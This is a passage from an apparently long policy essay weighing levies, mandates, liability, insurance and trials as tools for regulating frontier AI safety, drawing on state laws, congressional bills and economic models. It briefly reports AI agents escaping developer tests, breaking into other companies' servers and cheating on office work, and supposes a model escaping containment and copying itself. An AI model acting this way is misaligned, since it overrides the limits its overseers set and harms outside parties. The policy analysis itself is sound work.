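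However, the Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Still, *AI Audits*, a memo that compares the code with American state bills, reports that the code calls for independent evaluations of the model and independent reviews of its security.

California deliberately chose to require disclosure after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a much narrower, "very light-touch" successor to that bill. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature states that it wants more transparency but that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. New York's law contains the same statement. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers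 from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is closer to a performance standard. The final version replaced much of the bill's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, but they don't assess whether the plan is good. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which requires a company that sells shares to tell investors the truth about its business but doesn't require the business to be a good one.

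DLA Piper (2026) points out that state disclosure rules can help people well beyond the state, because anyone can read the published documents. But the rules may cover fewer models than legislators expected. California and New York define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. A developer that has trained a model above that threshold still has some duties, but its newer and more capable models could fall outside the rules for individual models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models.

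The fines differ even more. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In the earlier invented example, leaving alignment out saves a developer $30 million, so a single fine would not change its decision even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3 percent is $300 million, so a one-in-ten chance of paying it is an expected cost of $30 million, equal to the saving.

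At the federal level, AI companies' safety commitments have so far been voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a September accord with the White House. Missing it may embarrass a company but would not break the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups told Senate leaders that the government should write binding standards because transparency would keep falling short without them.

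#### Three bills and a plan from Anthropic

None of the three main proposals in Congress is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. They differ in who tests models and whether a model has to meet a federal standard.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill covering audits, incident reports and risk assessments. It would have overridden new state laws on those subjects, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. The revised version also has no binding federal safety standards, so the government could stop a model, but its developer would not know in advance how safe it had to be. Both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organizations to evaluate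 models.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. These rules make the bill the closest of the three to a requirement for alignment, and testing before internal use would cover models like the ones that escaped OpenAI's tests. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which works like a levy charged after the harm. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the bill would add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

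The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to its research. Limits on inputs could resemble Larsen and Dean's cap on compute. Apart from the emergency powers, most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. By then, at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, reaching the same capability would take about one-fifteenth as much training compute, so any compute threshold in the first set of standards could be badly out of date.

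Anthropic has promoted two very different sets of rules. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (October 2026) criticized a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the next month, is much stricter. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training.

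Amodei also suggests that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay is an alignment tax. A company that waited that long while its rivals carried on would need roughly 34 to 56 percent more training compute to catch up, given the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. That is an upper estimate, because its researchers could keep working with the older model. If the law made every company wait, each would still lose time but would not fall behind the others.

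### Who pays

A mandate funds safety work without a public budget by making developers pay for it. In the game with two developers, a company that aligned alone lost mostly because business went to its rival. When the law requires both to align, neither can win customers by skipping alignment, so each loses only the 5 that alignment costs. A rival that the law doesn't cover would still take some of their business.

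Customers pay part of the 5, because both companies can raise their prices at once. In a competitive market, the share that buyers pay is

*e*ₛ ÷ (*e*ₛ + *e*_d),

where *e*ₛ is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and *e*_d is the percentage by which demand shrinks. If supply responds three times as strongly as demand, buyers pay three-quarters. Suppose a law required monitoring like OpenAI's on all inference, adding 20 cents to each dollar of running costs. Customers would pay 15 cents of that and developers 5. The formula is only a guide for frontier AI, which has few sellers.

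It also applies only to costs that grow with use. An annual audit costs about the same whether a model answers a million questions or a billion, so it doesn't change the most profitable price. The company's owners bear that cost at first. If the cost drives some companies out of the market, those that remain may later charge customers more.

A developer that meets a standard pays nothing for the harm its system still does. With revenue of $10 billion and a misalignment score of 0.1, it would owe $1 billion under the levy but nothing under a standard with a limit of 0.2. This gives companies a reason to prefer a standard to a levy, and it leaves the government without revenue for inspectors. New York and Illinois have dealt with that by charging large developers assessments that support the regulators, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). In Illinois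 a developer may not operate a frontier model without paying its assessment.

#### What compliance costs

The most widely cited official estimates are for ordinary AI products. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A supporting study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

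These figures are a poor guide to costs for frontier models. They cover high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, and they predate both ChatGPT and the Act's rules for general-purpose models. They are also forecasts, not actual spending. For a frontier developer, paperwork is probably the smaller part of the cost. Suppose plans, reports and audits cost $5 million a year, and monitoring adds 20 percent to a $1 billion inference bill. The monitoring would cost $200 million. Process duties are cheap largely because they don't require a company to change its models.

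Even so, a cost that is trivial for a large company can be serious for a small one. The $5 million is 0.05 percent of $10 billion in revenue, 1 percent of $500 million and 10 percent of $50 million. Faivre and Cen see this as a reason to prefer taxes, because companies already have accountants to handle them but may have to hire a new team to comply with AI rules. In a political version of the objection, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

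Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. The Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that duties under the original FRONTIER Act varied with a developer's size. Because of these thresholds, the objection largely doesn't apply to current state laws. It is also hard to argue that the laws protect the biggest companies, since only they bear the full cost.

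The exemptions become harder to defend as small companies gain dangerous capabilities. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that a new law may then be needed. Revenue is a poor measure of that risk because a start-up can train a powerful model before it has any customers.

It would be better to test small companies' models and charge them little for it than to exempt them from testing. If government evaluators examined every sufficiently capable model, and developers shared the $100 million budget in proportion to revenue, a start-up with $10 million of the industry's $100 billion in revenue would pay $10,000. It would still have to pay to fix any problems the evaluators found.

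## Levies and limits under uncertainty and disagreement about risk

In the game with two developers, a levy above 15 and a well-enforced mandate worked equally well because the government knew what alignment cost and how much harm it prevented. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the standard economic analysis of this choice, shows that a regulator that knows the costs and benefits gets the same outcome whether it sets a price and lets companies respond or orders the right amount directly. The results differ only when the regulator is uncertain about those costs or benefits.

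Under a levy, the developer pays a set amount for each unit of safety work it leaves undone and decides how much to do. Under a limit, such as a mandatory minimum, the regulator sets the amount of work, whatever it ends up costing. If the regulator has misjudged the developer's costs, both policies lead to more or less safety work than is ideal, but by different margins.

### When a levy beats a limit

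Suppose a developer has done *q* units of safety work. One more unit is worth 100 − *bq* to society, in millions of dollars, so each unit is worth less than the one before. That unit costs the developer 20 + *cq*, which rises with *q* because the developer uses its cheapest methods first. The cost is equally likely to turn out 10 higher or 10 lower for every unit. The developer learns which before it does the work, but the regulator has to set its policy without knowing.

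If *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the best amount at average costs is where 100 − *q* = 20 + 4*q*, which is 16 units, and the last unit is worth 84. The regulator can order 16 units or charge 84 for each unit the developer leaves undone. If *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the best amount is still 16 units, but the right levy is 36 per unit.

| Slopes | Costs turn out | Ideal work | Work under the levy | Work under the limit |
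|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1, *c* = 4 | High | 14 | 13.5 | 16 |
| *b* = 1, *c* = 4 | Low | 18 | 18.5 | 16 |
| *b* = 4, *c* = 1 | High | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| *b* = 4, *c* = 1 | Low | 18 | 26 | 16 |

In both cases, society loses 2.5*e*² when the outcome is *e* units from the ideal. The limit's outcome is always 2 units off, for a loss of 10. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, the levy's outcome is half a unit off, for a loss of about 0.6, which is 9.4 less than under the limit. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the levy's outcome is 8 units off, for a loss of 160, which is 150 more than under the limit.

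Weitzman derives a general formula for this comparison. In the notation of the example, the levy's advantage over the limit is

σ²(*c* − *b*) ÷ (2*c*²),

where σ² is the variance of the cost shock, here 100. The levy wins if costs rise more steeply than benefits fall. When costs are nearly flat, a small error in the levy leads the developer to do far too much or far too little. When benefits are steep, being far from the right amount is expensive.

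The example also shows that wrongly choosing a levy can do more harm than wrongly choosing a limit. Weitzman notes that a price can be a disastrous choice in many more circumstances than a quantity can, which gives a cautious regulator a reason to lean toward limits. Larger cost shocks widen the difference. If costs could be 20 higher or lower, the levy's advantage in the first case would grow to 37.5 and the limit's advantage in the second to 600.

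### Where catastrophic AI risk fits

Benefits are steepest when slightly too much safety is only wasteful but slightly too little is disastrous. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would efficiently attract the cheapest operators, but too few might respond. Ordering the flights is less efficient but more likely to supply enough aircraft. Keeping a dangerous model inside its test environment looks similar, because stopping nine escape attempts out of ten may be worth little if the tenth succeeds.

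An abrupt danger favors a limit only if the regulator knows roughly how much safety is enough. Suppose a $4 billion disaster will happen unless the developer does some threshold amount of work, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 units. Each unit then has a 1 in 40 chance of being the one that prevents the disaster, so every unit is worth $100 million (*b* = 0). A levy of $100 million per unit produces the ideal amount of work whatever the costs turn out to be, while a limit loses $12.5 million on average if *c* is 4.

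The slope of costs may also be changing. As long as experienced safety researchers are scarce, each additional unit of work costs much more than the last, which favors a levy. Automated researchers could make costs much flatter, since a developer can run more of them at about the same price each. If *b* stays at 1 while *c* falls from 4 to 0.5, the levy's advantage of 9.4 becomes a disadvantage of 100.

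Uncertainty about how much harm the work prevents doesn't affect the choice by itself, because it hurts both policies equally. But it matters if benefits and costs move together. A model that is unusually hard to align may also be unusually dangerous, and a levy would let its developer cut back when safety is worth most. In the first case, suppose each unit is worth 5 more when costs are high and 5 less when they are low. The ideal amount becomes 15 units when costs are high and 17 when they are low. The levy still produces 13.5 and 18.5, so the limit of 16 is now better by about 3.

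A levy usually compares better with a uniform limit when there are several developers, because those with lower costs do more of the work under a levy, while a uniform limit makes everyone do the same amount. In the second case, if five developers shared the work and their costs varied independently, the levy would be better than the limit by 10 instead of worse by 150. But the frontier labs use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. A correlation above about 0.06 would make the limit better again.

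That calculation also assumes that one developer's work can replace another's, as with factories polluting the same air, but extra testing at Anthropic doesn't contain a model at OpenAI. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that when benefits are independent in this way, tradable limits are never the most efficient policy, which counts against letting a careless lab buy safety credits from a careful one. Saving credits for later has a similar problem, since Weitzman's (2019) *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing* finds that in a simple model, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity does better than permits that companies can save or borrow.

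Weitzman observes that prices are at a disadvantage when officials can easily check whether a company has reached a standard but can't measure its performance on a continuous scale. For example, officials can more easily see whether a mine has installed anti-pollution equipment than measure what seeps into the ground. Similarly, they can more easily judge a shutdown drill than measure the misalignment score *M* that a levy would multiply by revenue.

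On balance, limits are better for containment and other protections whose failure could be catastrophic and whose requirements engineers can specify. Levies are better for harms that grow roughly in proportion to misbehavior, such as agents cheating on office work, because each further reduction in misbehavior then brings about the same benefit. When a danger has an unknown threshold, the formula does not clearly favor either.

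### Combining a limit with a levy

A government can also require a minimum and charge a levy above it. In the second case (*b* = 4, *c* = 1), suppose every developer must do at least 14 units and pays 28 for each unit short of 20. If costs are high, another unit after 14 would cost more than 28, so the developer stops there and pays 168. If costs are low, it does 18 units and pays 56. The developer does the ideal number of units either way, but only because the example has just two possible costs. With more possible costs, a hybrid will often still come closer to the ideal than either policy alone.

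Another hybrid requires 18 units of safety work but lets the developer pay a fee of 44 for each missing unit. At the same two costs, it gives the same results as the hybrid with a mandatory minimum, but the results differ if the regulator has badly underestimated costs. If every unit costs 40 more than expected, the ideal is 8 units. A developer that can pay the fee does no safety work, while the mandatory minimum still produces 14 units. The minimum is too strict in that case, but for catastrophic risks, too much safety work is probably better than too little.

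A levy can also change automatically as evidence arrives. Choi and Connell propose such a tax for AI's effect on jobs in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*. Nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive, and a tax designed for one outcome does large damage in the other. Their tax would rise when real wages fall and become a subsidy when wages rise, so people with opposite forecasts could accept it in advance. A safety levy could similarly rise with the number of break-ins by AI agents, but it would adjust too late for a disaster that came without smaller incidents first.

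### When the developer thinks the risk is small

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator is unsure about costs. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) instead examine what happens when the developer and the regulator disagree about the danger. They conclude that requiring a trial and then deciding whether to grant approval works better than a levy.

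The model has two periods, a single developer and many households. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone, to a limited number of people as a trial, or to no one. The harm to outsiders grows with the number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the AI is. In the second period, the developer can release the AI widely or withdraw it.

An invented case shows how the model works. There are a million households. A licence is worth $10 to its user, and the developer charges $10 for it. Society thinks the harm to other people from each licence is equally likely to be $5 or $25, so it expects $15. The developer is certain the figure is $5, and suffers none of the harm. A trial with 500,000 users would definitely reveal the true figure. A smaller trial with *n* users has a chance of √(*n* ÷ 500,000) of doing so. Both periods count equally.

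| First-period decision | Expected gain to society over both periods |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −$2.5 million |
| Hold back and learn nothing | $0 |
| Trial with 500,000 users | $0 |
| Trial with 125,000 users | $625,000 |

Society expects to lose $5 on each licence in the first period. But a trial is still worthwhile, because it may show that the harm is only $5, in which case society gains $5 on every licence in the second period. The best trial has 125,000 users. It costs $625,000 in expected net harm and has an even chance of revealing the true level of harm, knowledge worth $2.5 million on average.

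#### Charging for harm after it happens

An ex-post levy makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs. If the developer shares society's estimate, it expects to pay $15 on a licence it sells for $10. Its profit then equals society's gain, so it chooses the trial with 125,000 users. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that, in their model, a levy on realized harm leads to the right decisions about testing and release whenever the developer and regulator agree on the risk.

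The optimistic developer expects to pay only $5 and keep $5 on every licence, so it releases the system to everyone, although the expected loss to society is $5 per licence. If the harm turns out to be $25, the developer will pay for all of it and regret the decision, but the harm will already have happened. An ex-post levy can influence a developer only through the harm the developer expects.

This disagreement may be common. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the dangers of AI, and Yann LeCun, who has dismissed such concerns as overblown. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, yet one of them must be badly wrong.

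#### Charging for expected harm in advance

The regulator could instead set an ex-ante levy at its own estimate of the harm, $15 per licence. Even the optimist would then lose $5 on each first-period sale and wouldn't release the system to everyone. If the trial reveals the actual harm, the regulator changes the levy to that amount in the second period. The developer then releases the system if the harm is $5 and withdraws it if the harm is $25.

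The difficulty is that the optimist runs too large a trial. It is sure that a trial will produce good news, so it values the information at $5 million, twice society's figure. It therefore tests on 500,000 users, and the additional harm cancels out society's whole gain. A levy of $20 per trial licence would reduce the optimist's trial to 125,000 users, but under the same levy, a developer that shared society's estimate would test on only about 31,000.

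The regulator would therefore have to base each developer's rate on that developer's beliefs, which the regulator can't observe. Asking developers wouldn't help, since they could pay less by pretending to be more worried than they were. In Guerreiro and colleagues' full model, a developer may also suffer some of the harm, and the levy has to correct for any error in the developer's estimate of that harm.

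A mandate avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the developer believes. The regulator allows a trial with at most 125,000 users, then approves the system if the evidence is good enough and otherwise orders its withdrawal. Any developer at least as optimistic as society sells as many licences as the regulator allows, so the outcome is the best available by society's estimate.

Developers sometimes choose limited releases on their own. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model intended to reveal risks before wider use. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the behavior they had predicted. In their model, however, an unregulated developer chooses too large a trial, so the fact that a trial is voluntary doesn't show that it is small enough.

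### How much the result proves

A mandate's advantage over an ex-ante levy is narrower than the headline of Guerreiro and colleagues' paper suggests. They show that, even with hidden beliefs, a well-chosen levy leads to the right final decision about release, though not to the right trial. The regulator sets the levy at zero for a system that is worth releasing and takes all the revenue from one that isn't.

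In the invented case, that error can be small. Suppose half of all developers are optimists, the rest share society's estimate, and the regulator knows this. The best single levy on trial licences is then about $18. Under it, optimists run trials with roughly 180,000 users and the other developers run trials with roughly 45,000. The levy achieves 90 percent of the mandate's average gain. The mandate's advantage would be greater if developers' beliefs varied more or the regulator knew less about them.

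The comparison also covers only linear levies, which charge the same amount for every licence. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a levy that matches the mandate. It charges nothing for a trial of exactly the right size, but for any other size it takes all the revenue plus the value the developer expects from the information. This levy works like a limit enforced by a fine, so the result supports thresholds over uniform rates more than prohibitions over financial charges.

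A trial is useful only if the company can reverse its decision. When a release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. In the invented case, a levy of $15 would also prevent the release, so the mandate would have no advantage. In their model, harm is proportional to the number of users, but an AI system that escaped during a trial and copied itself could do as much harm as one on general sale.

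#### Whose estimate counts

Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they don't count excessive caution as a cost if the regulator believes it is justified. If the optimist is right and each licence does $5 of harm, immediate release gains society $10 million over the two periods. The mandated trial gains about $3.1 million, because it keeps most people from using the system in the first period and may reveal nothing. If the harm is $25 per licence, immediate release loses $15 million before the developer withdraws the system, while the trial loses less than $2 million.

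The trial with 125,000 users is therefore better than immediate release if the chance of the higher harm is above about 34 percent. Society puts that chance at 50 percent and the developer puts it at zero, and choosing a policy instrument does not settle who is right. A regulator that exaggerates small risks could do real damage with the same mandate.

The model doesn't allow for a developer that is more worried than the regulator. Such a developer might run a smaller trial than the mandate permits, and the mandate wouldn't change that decision. This case seemed more plausible by late 2026, when employees and executives of AI companies were asking the government to help slow development.

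Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator can estimate the harm, know how much a trial of each size will reveal and interpret the results correctly. They mention that companies may capture their regulators, but leave this out of the model. A levy needs many of the same estimates, so a regulator's incompetence is not in itself a reason to prefer a levy. But if the regulator wrongly sets the limit at zero, nobody can release the system, whereas if it sets a levy somewhat too high, a developer with a very valuable product can still pay it and release the system.

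### Two models with different answers

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that a levy on expected harm can be the best policy. This conclusion differs from that of Guerreiro and colleagues mainly because developers and the regulator have the same beliefs in Gans's model.

Gans considers two competing technologies, either of which may be harmful. Scientists choose which to improve, and businesses choose which to use. People mostly learn about the harm by using the technologies. Left alone, scientists and businesses ignore any harm to others. A levy equal to the expected harm, given the evidence so far, corrects businesses' choices. It also leads scientists to divide their efforts correctly if their chances of success follow a particular formula.

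It can be worth improving a technology even when its present version is known to do more harm than good. Suppose the present version produces $10 of value and $15 of harm, and further research could raise the value to $20 without increasing the harm. Nobody should use the present version, but the improved one would have a net value of $5. A ban on using the technology would rule out that gain, while a levy of $15 would stop use of the present version and allow the improved one.

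Gans then supposes that officials can act only against a technology that has already proved harmful. The policies now rank as follows, from best to worst, though adjacent ones sometimes tie:

1. Liability for harm after it occurs
2. A levy on using the harmful technology
3. A ban on using it
4. A ban on research to improve it

Liability ranks first because it makes businesses consider unproven harm as well as proven harm. The levy does not apply to the untested alternative, so too many businesses may switch to it. A research ban ranks last because it lets companies keep using the harmful version but stops anyone from improving it.

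The ranking applies to moderate harms. If the harm in the example were $25, even the improved version would do more harm than good, and Gans accepts that very large known harms strengthen the case for a ban. Improving a technology is also no remedy if its harm grows in proportion to its power. That seems likely for a misaligned AI, since a more capable system can do more damage pursuing the wrong goal.

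#### Slower adoption of faster technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that harm grows with the technology's power. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

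In their main example, a disaster has a 20 percent initial probability of ever happening. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology at that point cannot stop using it. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one will ever come falls to about 8 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, over about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year and nearly 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

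A technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly, because the damage from a disaster grows faster too. A short delay also sacrifices little compared with the gains to come. Acemoglu and Lensman emphasize that the exact timings depend heavily on numbers nobody knows.

Companies adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A levy can correct this if it differs between sectors. Where μ is the current probability of a disaster, λ its rate of arrival if one is coming, and η the chance that a sector gets stuck, the levy is

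τ = μλη × (δ − γ) ÷ (ρ − *g*) × *Q*.

Here δ is the damage to society, γ the part that falls on the company, ρ the discount rate, *g* the technology's growth rate and *Q* its quality. A small error in estimating growth can make a very large difference to the levy. Suppose the damage in a sector is four times output, the company bears half of it, and the discount rate is 4 percent. The initial levy is then 71 percent of the sector's output if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, but 500 percent, which amounts to a ban, if it grows by 3.8 percent.

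Officials may not be able to set a separate rate for every sector. A uniform levy slows adoption everywhere but can't change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Because those companies bear so little of the harm, they would still be among the first to adopt it under a uniform levy. The government can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a long enough safety record, and let other sectors use it in the meantime. Combining this temporary ban with a uniform levy works better than either alone.

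| Analysis | Do developers and regulator agree on the risk? | How people learn about it | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gans | Yes | By using the technology | Levy on expected harm, or liability if officials must wait for proof |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Yes | As time passes without a disaster | Different levy for each sector, or a uniform levy with temporary bans |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | No | Through a trial | Limited trial, then approval |

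People disagree about how risky frontier AI is, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. Both facts weaken the case for charging for harm only after it occurs. A regulator could still set a levy in advance, based on its own estimate of the risk, but the levy might have to be so high for the most dangerous systems that it would work like a ban.

### Liability and damages that no company can pay

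Liability is a levy that courts collect for the victims after harm occurs. Its practical advantage over the other policies is that nobody has to estimate the harm in advance. A court still has to measure the damage and connect it to a particular model, which may be hard if agents from several companies were involved.

An optimistic developer underestimates what it will have to pay, and limited assets make the problem worse. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a cap on payments encourages excessive risk even when everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose the developer in the invented case can't pay more than the $10 it earned from each licence. It pays $5 if the harm is $5 and $10 if the harm is $25, or $7.50 on average, so it expects a profit of $2.50 per licence even though it agrees that the average harm is $15.

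A $15 levy charged in advance would take the full $10, leaving the developer nothing to gain from selling. The same cap would still distort the trial. Once the levy has taken all its first-period revenue, the developer loses nothing more by adding users, so it would test on 500,000 people. A limit on the size of the trial isn't affected by how much money the developer has.

#### Punitive damages for near misses

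In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much greater risk. His aim is to make developers pay for disasters too large to compensate.

Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $100 million. The same fault has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $10 million accident that the company can pay for. If *H* is the expected harm that no court could collect and *s* is the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive damages should be

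*H* ÷ *s* = $100 million ÷ (1/20) = $2 billion.

The company then expects to pay $100 million for the risk of the disaster, and pays while it still exists. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage when they broke into other companies in July 2026, but under this approach a court could also have considered the damage that the same failure might have caused with a stronger model.

The proposal depends on the causes of a potential disaster also causing smaller accidents. If the chance of a warning accident were 1 in 2,000, the damages would have to be $200 billion, which few developers could pay. Courts would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that never happened, and the two sides' experts might differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is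 200 times the compensation.

Punitive damages could reduce the disagreement that weakens ordinary liability. Developers are more likely to agree about fairly common accidents than about a disaster with no precedent, though an optimistic developer may also doubt that the smaller accident will happen. A company that has just paid $2 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to reconsider the risk.

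#### Compulsory insurance

If developers must carry insurance, they pay a premium before any harm occurs instead of paying for the harm afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues include mandatory insurance among the measures that work better than liability alone when a company's assets are limited. Mandatory insurance also replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's. In the invented case, an insurer that expected $15 of harm per licence would charge at least $15, and even the optimist would not release the system to everyone.

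Insurers could also do some of the regulator's work by offering lower premiums to companies that test their shutdown systems and contain their agents properly. To offer such discounts, insurers would need to measure alignment, and they would face the same difficulties as a tax authority.

Competition between insurers could push premiums too low. If one insurer expects $15 of harm and another expects $6, the developer will buy from the second. Premiums then reflect the estimate of the most optimistic insurer that can meet the legal requirements. Requiring insurers to hold a minimum amount of money in reserve would help, but officials would need their own estimate of the risk to set that minimum.

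Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. If no insurer will cover a system, compulsory insurance effectively bans it. If the law requires only $10 billion of cover, the developer has little reason to worry about damage above that amount, beyond the possible loss of its own assets.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, requires operators of large nuclear reactors to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and it limits their liability beyond that. A similar scheme for AI would give companies a reason to watch one another's safety practices, since each would help pay for the others' accidents, but the public would still bear losses above the limit. The government could charge developers a premium for carrying that risk, but it would have to base the premium on its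 own estimate of the expected harm, as it would with a levy charged before any harm occurs.

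## Passing, enforcing and coordinating a levy or a requirement

In the United States, a levy may need fewer votes to pass than a mandate. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but tax and spending measures can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen consider this a significant advantage of taxing AI when Congress is otherwise gridlocked.

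### What fits in a budget bill

The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal revenue or spending, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. The provision then drops out of the bill unless 60 senators vote to keep it. In 2021 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such objections, decided that a $15 minimum wage broke the rule, even though the Congressional Budget Office expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years.

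By that standard, a levy on revenue, tokens or electricity should survive, while a duty to run shutdown drills or get approval before release would almost certainly fail. It is less clear whether a levy on revenue multiplied by measured misalignment would survive. The rule counts changes to the terms on which the government collects revenue, so a requirement to take the tests that determine the levy might be allowed. But such a levy raises less money the more it reduces misalignment, so an opponent could fairly call it a safety rule written as a tax.

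Careful drafting can sometimes get around the restriction on reconciliation bills. In 2025, Senate Republicans tried to use one to limit state AI laws by offering new federal broadband money only to states that held off on regulating AI. The parliamentarian accepted the provision, but the Senate then removed it, 99 to 1. A safety requirement might be included in a bill the same way, as a condition of a tax credit.

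Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Reconciliation would let them pass a levy through the Senate with a simple majority, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In January 2016, Barack Obama vetoed a reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of the Affordable Care Act, and Republicans in Congress couldn't override him. A levy Trump would sign would probably attract enough Republicans to reach 60 votes anyway, so reconciliation gives levies only a small advantage over mandates until the presidency changes hands.

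The tax most likely to pass might do little for alignment. The Democrats who have proposed AI taxes mostly want money for workers, health care and education, and a tax on tokens or data centers would raise it without requiring anyone to test a model.

Requirements can also take effect without a new act of Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety requirements for frontier developers, but no state has enacted a levy on misalignment. A president can impose some requirements under existing law, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A new federal levy needs a new law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

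### Tax collectors and model testers

Governments already know how to administer taxes. Faivre and Cen point out that tax agencies can check new filings against the records they hold on many AI companies, and that independent public auditors already exist. A levy could therefore start sooner than a new regulator and do some good while officials develop standards and learn to audit AI systems.

Existing tax agencies can collect levies on revenue, profits and electricity, but these levies don't fall when a developer aligns its system better. A levy that rewards alignment depends on the misalignment score *M*, which tax accountants can't establish. Having these agencies in place is therefore a good reason to use a levy to raise money, but only a weak reason to use one to change how developers build their systems.

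A tax agency can rely on another agency's judgment. Americans who renovate historic buildings can claim a federal tax credit only if the National Park Service certifies the work. Similarly, an AI testing center could certify each model's score, and the Internal Revenue Service could collect the levy. But the center would need the same experts and the same access to models as one that enforced a performance standard. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for such experts.

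The levy would require more testing than a standard would. Suppose a standard sets a maximum *M* of 0.2 and a model misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks. A sample of 100 tasks will usually put the figure between about 1 and 9 percent, which is enough to pass the model. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, each hundredth of *M* adds $100 million to the levy. Someone would have to judge about 3,500 tasks to measure an *M* of 0.1 to within a hundredth.

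Tax collection is also slow. The Internal Revenue Service normally has three years after a company files its return to demand more tax, and the company can contest the demand in court before paying. By then the taxed model may be several generations old. A regulator with the power to halt a model can act within days, which is a large advantage if agents are already breaking into other companies' servers.

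### When a charge becomes a permission

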